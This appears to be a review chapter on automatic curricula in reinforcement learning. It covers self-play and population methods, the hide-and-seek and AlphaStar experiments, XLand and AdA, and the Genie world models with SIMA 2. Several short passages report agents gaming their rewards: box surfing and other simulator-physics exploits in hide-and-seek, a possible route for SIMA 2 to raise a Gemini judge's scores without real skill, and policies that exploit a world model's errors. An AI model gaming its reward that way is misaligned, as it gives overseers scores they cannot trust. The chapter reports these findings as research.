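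MAGELLAN was the only method without groups of goals defined by experts to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. The same kind of teacher learned faster when it had these groups, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. That teacher explored by picking a group at random, so about a fifth of its random choices were impossible goals, compared with about four fifths of MAGELLAN's.

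MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average for goals the learner had never practised, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. When the goal was to grow a carnivore, MAGELLAN's error was 0.30.

These experiments compared MAGELLAN only with teachers that estimated learning progress in another way or sampled goals uniformly. The results therefore show that MAGELLAN estimates progress well, but not that progress is a better target than intermediate difficulty. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a small model and controlled world to real-world learning.

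They also replaced all the training goals with new ones at several points during training. When the learner was partway through learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN recognised the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and kept choosing them, and it did about as well as the method with expert groups. When the learner was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN's predictions could not guide the choice of goals, and the method with expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner.

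## How do competing agents become each other's curriculum?

In asymmetric self-play, one agent earns a reward for finding tasks that the other can't do. In an ordinary competitive game, each side only tries to win, but when one side finds a better strategy, the other has a new problem to solve. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

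A one-player version of Go shows how an opponent gives a player more to learn. The player tries to surround as much of the board as possible, and the best solution is to place stones all along the edge. Once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns this into real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

A changing opponent also helps with exploration. In a fixed environment, a learner may never discover better actions unless it tries some that look worse than its current choice. When the opponent keeps changing, that choice stops working, so even a learner that always picks the action that looks best ends up trying new ones.

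The simplest way to get such an opponent is self-play, in which the learner plays copies of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

### When a better strategy isn't progress

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors favours rock. Training against itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the one before, but after three steps the learner is back where it started.

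Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate this kind of cycling from real improvement. They write φ(v, w) for agent v's result against agent w, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and the ratings settle every match:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a cyclic game, each agent's results against all the others average to zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

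Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A draws with C. If we use each agent's average result as its rating, including a draw against itself, A gets 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1.

| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A against C | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 points.

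Self-play works well on the transitive part because beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones, but this isn't true of the cyclic part. In Colonel Blotto, one of the games that Balduzzi and colleagues studied, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, which beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0.

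One remedy is to train a population instead of a single agent. The algorithm plays every pair of agents against each other and finds a mixture of them that no member can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium). It then trains a new agent against that mixture and adds it to the population. This process can stop too early, because once the population contains weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, an even mixture of them may be unbeatable even though stronger versions of each exist.

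Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train each agent in the mixture only against those it beats or ties with. Training rock against scissors makes it a better rock, whereas training it against paper would make it more like scissors and reduce the variety. With the same amount of training, this method produced stronger populations than the alternatives in Blotto and in a continuous variant of it. The final agent from self-play did worst, but a population of every agent self-play had produced slightly outperformed the ordinary Nash method in Blotto, so keeping old opponents can evidently provide much of the benefit.

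### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI hide-and-seek game in which the challenges did escalate. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random rooms and walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

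A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. After that, each hider gets +1 per step if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the 18-metre-square arena gets −10. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

All the agents use the same network, with 1.6 million parameters, and train by self-play with PPO. The strategies appeared in this order:

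| Stage | New strategy | Total episodes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride a box to the fort ("box surfing") | 380 million |
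| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues' default model needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of training to reach the fourth stage. With batches a quarter of the default size or smaller, training never converged.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the surfing. To surf, a seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box beside it, grabs the box and moves. The simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so the box travels with the seeker on top. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders fled the arena carrying boxes as shields.

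The fifth and sixth stages therefore depend on an unintended feature of the simulator. Without it, progress would presumably have stopped at the fourth stage. The agents also surprised the researchers without exploiting a loophole. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers were still immobile, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in.

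Domain randomisation, as well as competition, contributed to the curriculum. When Baker and colleagues removed the random walls, only four stages appeared, and when they also limited each team to one agent, only two did.

### Did the skills carry over?

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, the team trained them further on five new tasks. The team compared their results with those of an untrained network and a network trained to visit rarely seen states.

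The hide-and-seek learner did slightly better than both the untrained network and the exploration-trained network on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. It was slightly worse than the exploration-trained network at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each wall. On the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, it reached the same final reward as the untrained network but learned more slowly, even though it had built forts throughout its training.

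Baker and colleagues also tested policies saved at each stage and found that later ones weren't reliably better at tasks outside the game. On the return-to-start task, the stage 6 policy did 20% better than the stage 1 policy. But on the two building tasks, a policy from stage 1, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The researchers suspect that the network stores its skills in an entangled form that is hard to reuse.

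### Leagues of past and present opponents

Self-play can fall back into a cycle when the learner forgets how to beat an old strategy. Leibo and colleagues note that successful systems usually train against a large and varied set of past policies as well as the latest one.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained competing agents against each other on a large scale. Players run an economy and an army in real time while seeing only part of the map, and strategies often form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DeepMind (2019) first trained the network to imitate human games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.

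The next phase was a league of agents that trained against one another. It had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and each main agent had one "main exploiter" and two "league exploiters" (*TStarBot-X*, 2020). The roles differ in whom they play:

- Main agents play the whole league, including saved past versions, and meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently. If three opponents win 60%, 30% and 10% of their games against a main agent, they might supply 60%, 30% and 10% of its practice. Main agents also play some ordinary self-play games.
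- Main exploiters play only the current main agents. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, because its job is to find a weakness that the main agent must then fix.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses shared across the league.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached the top league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system did so in the full game, under conditions professionals had approved.

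A league doesn't guarantee variety. *TStarBot-X* reports that in a smaller re-creation of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters, the agent kept improving but strategic diversity was severely limited. AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from human play, which helped. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals and reports that they became much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) makes variety an explicit objective, arguing that training otherwise gets stuck in cycles that are easy to exploit.

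### Choosing the opponent and the level together

AlphaStar's league selects opponents, while methods like PLR select levels. MAESTRO (2023) selects an opponent and a level together. The table gives made-up regret values for four such pairs.

| | Open arena | Walled arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.70 | |

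A teacher that picks the opponent and the level separately, each by its average regret, chooses opponent A in the walled arena, where regret is 0.5. The most useful practice is against opponent B in the same arena, where regret is 0.9. B might have a lower average than A because it is an expert at ambushes, which are harmless in the open.

Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on LaserTag, a two-player game in a walled arena, and on car racing. As training went on, the arenas had more walls and the tracks had more sharp turns. The method only covers two-player zero-sum games.

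### A teacher that watches the learner play

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, July 2026) addresses teams of any size. Its teacher, VIP, is a language model that accepts video. After each round of training, VIP receives a recording of one game, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then recommends the next task. A separate program matches its answer to the closest valid task.

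Video can show progress that a score doesn't capture. In one StarCraft battle, the learner's team came to clearly outnumber the enemy, then lost to the last enemy unit. Its win rate on the task was 0%, so wins alone would have given a teacher no reason to continue. VIP kept the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers trained teams on 16 tasks in a row, then gave them the same amount of further practice on each of three unfamiliar maps. The table shows average win rates over five runs.

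| Test map | VIP | VIP without video | Random tasks | No curriculum | Better of two PLR versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% | 4% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% | 3% |

Video clearly helped on two of the maps, but not on the first, where the differences between VIP, its text-only version and random tasks are well within the margin of error. PLR often did worse than no curriculum, which Pantè and colleagues take as evidence against numerical scores. But they tested only positive value loss and MaxMC, the two stand-ins for regret that had already proved unreliable elsewhere, and not the learnability score.

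The enemy troops follow the game's scripted AI, which doesn't learn, and VIP chooses from a fixed list of tasks. So despite the paper's title, this isn't an autocurriculum in Leibo and colleagues' sense. Pantè and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Dharna, Lu and Clune that combines foundation models with self-play, in which the opponents change.

### Can competition keep producing new problems?

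Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity if the environment is rich enough. But they call hide-and-seek's space of strategies "inherently bounded" and expect no further stages without changes to the game.

In Go, the limit is too distant to matter much in practice. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human opening patterns and later dropped some of them for new variations, as Leibo and colleagues point out, but all these discoveries were about Go.

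New strategies aren't necessarily useful. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if every agent has its own weakness, their method will keep adding specialists that each exploit one opponent but are no better against the rest.

Leibo and colleagues see cooperation as a second source of problems. If everyone overfishes a shared lake, the group can punish offenders, but then each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Solving that problem creates another, and they argue the sequence might continue indefinitely. They draw mainly on human institutions to support this, although agents in one simulation did learn to punish overuse. They also doubt that autocurricula alone will produce enough variety, since other animals compete and cooperate too. They think humans accumulated so many innovations because a long cultural memory kept old ones from being lost.

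Neither of the two main successes relied on competition alone, since hide-and-seek also used randomly generated walls and AlphaStar also learned from human games. In both, people fixed the physics, the available actions and what counted as winning before training began. Baker and colleagues say their simulator is easy to extend, but people would have to add any new objects or rules, which might well produce a seventh stage of strategy.

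## What happens when the task space is made very large?

Baker and colleagues expected no further stages of hide-and-seek unless someone changed the game. The game changes from one task to the next in XLand, a three-dimensional simulator from DeepMind. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues used it to train a learner that could play games it had never practised, including hide-and-seek (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021).

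### Goals made of true-or-false statements

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is the terrain and the starting positions of everything in it. The game defines a goal for each player. The other players follow their own policies, which may be earlier learners or a script that does nothing. The learner receives first-person images of the world and its own goal, but not the other players' goals.

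Goals consist of predicates, which are statements about the world that are either true or false. A predicate says that one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another, or that it isn't. The things can be players, floors or objects, and the objects come in three colours and four shapes. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. Here is an example with two options:

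[hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)]
or
[near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

reward = max over options of (min over the predicates in that option)

If the learner stands next to the yellow sphere with empty hands and sees an opponent who is also empty-handed, the first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the learner earns one point for that step. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, so no return can exceed 900. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player, see(me, opponent) for the seeker and not see(opponent, me) for the hider.

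These few parts produce an enormous number of games. With about 200 predicates, there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three of them for one option. Three such options give about 2 × 10^18 goals, and a goal for each of two players gives about 5 × 10^36 games. (The paper's figure is more than 10^37, slightly higher than this calculation allows.) Terrain multiplies the total again, since a nine-by-nine grid of tiles has more than 10^16 usable layouts. However, the count includes duplicates. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't" and "hold a yellow cube or don't" are different formulas, but both reward the player whatever it does.

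### How the training works

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for a given learner. Stooke and colleagues therefore adapted the training in three ways:

1. Over hours, the teacher changes the mixture of tasks by filtering them. It draws a random task and runs both the learner and a control policy, which acts at random, for ten episodes each. It keeps the task if the learner rarely scores high, the learner usually beats the control, and the control does badly. In the paper's illustrations, the control must average less than 5 points, and the learner must beat it by at least 2 points in all ten episodes without ever scoring more than 450.
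2. Over the same hours, population-based training adjusts the filter. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one clearly outperforms another, a copy of the better learner replaces the worse one, with slightly altered thresholds. Thresholds that help early in training can therefore give way to others later.
3. Over days, a new generation replaces the old. The new learners begin by imitating the best learner of the previous generation, which also joins the pool of co-players.

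The comparison with the control filters out impossible tasks, because no agent can do better than a random policy on them. But it also filters out solvable tasks on which the learner has not yet made progress. The usual proxies for regret miss these tasks too.

For the first two of the five generations, the researchers changed the reward to encourage exploration. Once the learner had satisfied a goal, it earned its next reward for making the goal false again, then for making it true, and so on. This resembles the "reverse" version of asymmetric self-play, with one agent in both roles. The ordinary reward discourages exploration, because a learner that can't see its reward risks lowering it whenever it disturbs something.

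### Why an average score won't do

A learner might collect 800 points in an easy game and 20 in a hard one, and the 20 could be the better performance. An average of raw returns would mostly reflect the games with large returns. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the learner's return on each game by the best return that any mixture of their trained agents achieves on it. They then take the 0th to 50th percentiles of these normalised scores.

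One learner ranks above another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and strictly higher on at least one. Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 on four games out of ten and 0 on the other six, while a generalist scores 0.3 on all ten. The specialist has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the generalist ranks higher because the specialist scores zero at every percentile up to the median. Some pairs of learners can't be ranked, because each is ahead at a different percentile.

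The best return used in the calculation comes from other trained agents, so a score of 100% doesn't mean perfect play. If those agents are weak at a game, the learner can score well over 100% and still play it badly.

### What the XLand learner could do

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 world-game combinations with each of seven co-players. "Participation" is the share of tasks on which the learner earned any reward.

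| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The researchers examined the remaining 5% and concluded that no human could solve those tasks either. Many required the learner to make an uncooperative opponent hold something. So the learner earned some reward on every feasible test task, although one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count.

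The task filter mattered most. In a separate experiment, removing it cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, while removing population-based training cut the score by about 20%. Learners trained from scratch without the filter or the exploration reward acquired no meaningful behaviour.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. In one task, a purple pyramid sat on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator never produced. The learner threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. In another, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, found an arrangement that worked and then left them alone, although it received no signal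 that it was earning reward.

The researchers call this experimentation, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that the learner has a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it has no better strategy. That explanation fits both episodes but doesn't account for the learner's ability to recognise success.

Some hand-written tasks defeated it completely:

- When a chasm separated the learner from its target, it fell in and stayed there instead of building a bridge. No training world contained a place it couldn't get out of.
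- It failed when it had to build several ramps in a row.
- It never worked out that it could lead a co-player who was following it onto a particular floor.

The last failure disappeared after 30 minutes of further training on the task. On a selection of hand-written tasks, 30 minutes of training raised the learner's average from 39% of the maximum return to 77%. A new learner trained for the same time reached 9% and usually earned nothing. The earlier broad training therefore gave the learner a useful starting point even where zero-shot transfer was poor.

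### XLand 2.0: rules that the learner has to discover

In the original XLand, the physical rules are always the same. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added "production rules". Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. When the condition is met, those objects vanish and others appear. Some or all of a task's rules can be hidden from the learner.

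In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the learner has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the learner needs. Nobody can reliably solve this on the first attempt, so the learner gets several trials. Each lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets and the learner keeps its memory. Its network's weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement between trials comes from what it remembers. Training across many tasks to improve this kind of fast learning is called meta-reinforcement learning.

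The generator picks a goal and works backwards, adding a chain of one to four rules that produce the objects the goal requires. It then adds as many as ten irrelevant objects. It also adds dead-end rules, which use up needed objects and can make the task unsolvable, so a learner that triggers every rule it can find will often fail.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, AdA, trained on this space for about five weeks on 64 specialised processors. In the first week, the researchers trained a smaller network for AdA to imitate at the start of its own training. A larger network with 265 million parameters in its memory module did poorly when it had nothing to imitate. Networks that could look back at individual past moments succeeded in adapting, but a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running state, did not.

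### How AdA compared with people

Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the human players did better with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans' did. More trials also raised AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks from the generator.

This supports the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, if time is counted from the first trial. By then, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in worlds of the same kind, while the people had done 23 practice tasks and had a lifetime of experience handling objects. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers tried to correct for this by rescaling each group's results to its own best score.

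AdA and human players each solved tasks that the other couldn't. AdA solved one that required moving eight objects on a small plateau without knocking them off. People solved Spacer Tool, in which the player has to push two objects together using a third because touching either destroys it. AdA failed this task even after the researchers showed it a successful human attempt from AdA's own viewpoint, although such demonstrations helped on several simpler tasks. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's training tasks, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that Spacer Tool was too far from anything AdA had practised.

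### Curricula against uniform sampling

The researchers compared three ways of choosing tasks from the pool. The first sampled them uniformly, and the second used a filter like XLand's, with a control policy that does nothing. The third used a version of level replay that favoured tasks on which AdA's value predictions were still wrong in the last trial. They ignored errors from earlier trials because a learner that is still exploring is bound to make some.

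Both adaptive methods clearly outperformed uniform sampling, and level replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. Both methods also reached a given score with less computation, even counting the computation used to test candidate tasks. Each condition had only one training run, but five runs of one version of AdA differed very little.

This is a better result for adaptive curricula than several in smaller domains, where training on random levels worked nearly as well. A likely reason is that few randomly drawn XLand tasks suit the learner at any moment. Early in training, both adaptive methods favoured simpler tasks, such as those with fewer hidden rules. But the comparison had no control that sampled randomly from easy tasks alone, so we can't tell how much that would have helped here. In the robot benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, this change accounted for most of the gain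 on random test levels.

### Smaller worlds that anyone can run

DeepMind did not release XLand, so outside researchers could not repeat these experiments. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the system of rules and goals as an open-source grid world. For example, a rule might turn a blue pyramid next to a purple square into a red circle, and the goal might be to place that circle beside a green one. Both the rules and the goal are hidden from the learner. The package has up to three million ready-made sets of rules, with as many as 18 rules in a task, and runs millions of steps per second on graphics processors.

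Nikulin and colleagues found that their baseline learners did poorly even on the least varied tasks, particularly on new problems. Fast simulation alone therefore didn't reproduce AdA's success, although the baselines were much simpler than AdA. Rutherford and colleagues later tested Sampling for Learnability in the same grid world.

*Craftax* (2024) focuses more on long sequences of skills within one large, randomly generated world. It extends the game Crafter and runs 169 times faster, and existing methods made little progress on it when it was released. *Kinetix* (2024) simulates two-dimensional physics. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used it when they found that changes to the learner helped under every teacher they tried.

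### What the large numbers count

XLand 2.0 can express at least 10^40 tasks, but AdA's training pool held 25 billion, and that figure is itself a product of 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Bauer and colleagues varied these numbers in two experiments, which used three pools:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
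| Empty room | 1, with 5,000 starting arrangements | 50,000 | 250 million |

In the first experiment, learners trained on the large pool did better on unseen tasks than those trained on the small one. The gap was wider for the larger of the two networks, probably because large networks overfit a small pool more easily. The large pool has both more terrain and more games, so the result can't show which helped.

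The second experiment compared the small pool with the empty room, which had slightly more tasks but no variety of terrain. With varied terrain, performance kept improving up to the largest network tested, which had 75 million parameters in its memory module. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse. The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups had imitated different networks early in training and each was tested on tasks from its own pool. Still, the 5,000 starting arrangements multiplied the number of tasks without adding new rules or goals, and they did not substitute for different terrain.

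Larger networks also need more computation for each training step. AdA's performance rose steadily with network size when every network trained for the same number of steps, but when every network used the same amount of computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters and larger networks did worse.

All of these tasks come from one grammar, which combines objects of a few shapes and colours with a few relations between them. Another billion tasks would add new combinations of those relations, but no task in which the learner has to count, read or bargain. Even the hand-written tests use the same objects and relations, so success on them shows transfer only within XLand. The large task space still helped a good deal, since one learner could play unfamiliar games and work out hidden rules in a few minutes. Its clearest failures, such as the chasm and Spacer Tool, were on kinds of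 problem that its training tasks rarely or never included.

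## Can a learned world model supply the environments?

The learner in XLand could encounter only objects and relations that DeepMind's programmers had written into the simulator. A generative world model replaces the simulator with a neural network that learns from recordings what tends to follow each action. In principle, it could produce an environment resembling anything in its training data without anyone writing the rules.

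### Genie: learning the controls from video

World models usually learn from recordings that include the player's actions. The internet holds a huge amount of gameplay video, but hardly any of it shows which buttons the player pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a model without those labels. It has three parts:

1. The video tokeniser compresses each frame into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, so the model predicts a modest number of symbols instead of every pixel.
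2. The latent action model guesses what the player did between one frame and the next. Its encoder sees both frames and picks one of eight codes. Its decoder must then redraw the later frame from the earlier ones and the codes.
3. The dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens and codes so far.

With x for frames, z for tokens and a for codes, the last two parts are:

a_t = encoder(x_1, …, x_{t+1})

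predicted x_{t+1} = decoder(x_1, …, x_t; a_1, …, a_t)

predicted z_{t+1} = dynamics(z_1, …, z_t; a_1, …, a_t)

The decoder is not given the frame it has to reconstruct, so the code must carry the most important change. Eight codes are enough to represent something like "jump" or "move left" but too few to describe the whole picture.

To play, a person supplies a starting image, which can be a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks a code from 0 to 7. Genie generates the next frame, and the person picks again. The latent action model's encoder and decoder are no longer needed, because the player supplies the codes. The codes have no labels, so the player has to learn what each one does by trying it. Bruce and colleagues found that a code kept its meaning from one image to another.

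The researchers started with 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games and filtered them down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. The finished model has 10.7 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the dynamics model. To test how much control the codes give, the researchers measured how much less accurate the generated frames were when random codes replaced the inferred ones. A larger drop means the codes have more effect. On this measure, a latent action model that took raw pixels as input scored 1.91, against 1.33 for one that took tokens, so the tokeniser probably discards some information about movement.

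The paper includes one small test with a learner. The researchers took videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and labelled each step with one of the eight codes. They trained a policy to predict the expert's code from what was on the screen, then used a small set of recordings with real button presses to match codes to buttons. With as few as 200 examples of real button presses, the policy did as well as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions. This is good evidence that the codes are consistent, but the policy was imitating an expert in the ordinary game, and no learner trained inside a world that Genie had generated.

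Genie would have been a poor training environment because its memory held only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and it produced about one frame per second.

### Genie 2, 3 and 4

The later versions generate three-dimensional worlds. In Genie 2, the player starts from a single image and moves with a keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024, *Genie 2*). Genie 3 works directly from text. It also lets a user change the weather or add a character by typing while the world is running, a feature called "promptable world events" (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Genie 4 adds sound and speech, and was announced on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*.

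| Model | Output | Speed | How long a world holds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, February 2024 | 2D, 160 by 90 pixels | About 1 frame per second | 16 frames of memory |
| Genie 2, December 2024 | 3D | Real time only in a lower-quality version | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the published examples |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | 3D, 720p | 24 frames per second | A few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute |
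| Genie 4, October 2026 | 3D, with sound | Real time | A few minutes |

The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That figure probably refers to visual memory, since DeepMind says both models support "a few minutes" of interaction.

The documented weaknesses of these models have changed less than their image quality. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that objects and details can shift or drift, especially in longer runs, after several edits or when the user moves around a scene. Interactions among several independent agents remain difficult, and the model can't reproduce real places accurately. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the last two problems for Genie 3 as well, along with a narrow range of actions for the agent. A user can add a storm or a new character by typing a prompt, but an agent in the world mostly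 just moves.

These limits restrict the kinds of task available for training more than the number of worlds. A learner can't practise fetching a key from another room if the key may have vanished by the time the learner gets there. A two-minute XLand episode might fit within the limits, but a full game of StarCraft would not.

DeepMind wrote that Genie 2 could allow training in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds", and its Genie 3 announcement describes "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". In both cases it demonstrated SIMA, an agent that had already learned to follow written instructions in 3D games outside these generated worlds. SIMA opened a red or a blue door on request in a Genie 2 world, and it moved around Genie 3 worlds to pursue a set of goals. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe this as a test of compatibility with future agent training. Neither announcement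 reports that an agent learned anything in a generated world, and the Genie 4 page still lists agents learning new skills under future applications.

The word "curriculum" also implies a teacher that chooses among the worlds, and neither announcement describes one.

### SIMA 2: adding goals and rewards

A world model predicts what the agent will see next, but reinforcement learning also needs a goal and a reward. XLand can check whether a purple sphere is near a black cube because it stores the position of every object. Genie produces images without a list of objects, and it receives no information about the agent's goal.

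In *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind's SIMA Team fills both gaps with Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models:

1. The teacher, a Gemini model, looks at the current state of the world and proposes an instruction that the learner can probably carry out from there.
2. The learner, a smaller Gemini model that the team fine-tuned on gameplay, sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.
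3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The scoring rubric covers whether the learner completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions.
4. The learner trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The team wrote the rubric by adjusting it until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset.

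The first test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. It used a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries", to test the scoring separately from the choice of tasks. The learner succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks at first, but passed the threshold on all of them by the end. Its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

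In the full version, the teacher chose the tasks. It had instructions to focus on skills that advance the game, and it received the learner's scores, so it could return to weak areas such as ASKA's unusual crafting menu. Afterwards, people guided the learner through the early stages of the game. The learner got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The original SIMA 2 had acted in Genie 3 worlds but had not been trained in them. In a further experiment, the team trained it there and tested it in other Genie 3 worlds, using mostly navigation tasks. The training worlds were urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the test worlds were natural scenes, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is direct evidence that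 practice in one set of generated worlds can help in another.

The evidence is thin, and the team calls it preliminary. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so a learner that had found ways to raise its scores without getting better at the tasks would also have appeared to improve. The finished shelter in ASKA is evidence independent of the judge, but the Genie experiment had no such check. The team also fixed the experiment's urban and natural tasks in advance, so it doesn't show a teacher choosing worlds to suit the learner. In ASKA, the team didn't compare Gemini's choice of tasks with random or easy ones, which often did surprisingly well against adaptive teachers in other domains.

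The loop also depended on starting with a capable learner. Without fine-tuning on gameplay, Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks across the training environments. SIMA 2 learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning. People proposed most of the reinforcement learning tasks, and success was checked automatically.

According to its published list of limitations, Genie 3 loses track of a scene after a few minutes, and agents in it can do little except move. It therefore covers a small part of the environments Clune had in mind in 2019, when he proposed a model that could produce any type of environment. *SIMA 2* nevertheless describes Genie as a "universal world model" of that kind.

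### When the learner finds the model's mistakes

A learned world model sometimes makes mistakes. In one demonstration of Genie 2, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing. Such mistakes matter for training because an agent trained in the model will exploit any that raise its reward.

Suppose J(π) is the return that policy π would earn in the real environment, and e(π) is the model's error for that policy. Then

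return in the model = J(π) + e(π)

Training searches for the policy with the highest return in the learned model, so it favours policies whose return the model greatly overestimates. A model can be accurate for the behaviour in its training recordings and still be badly wrong about the learner's final policy, because nobody in the recordings behaved that way.

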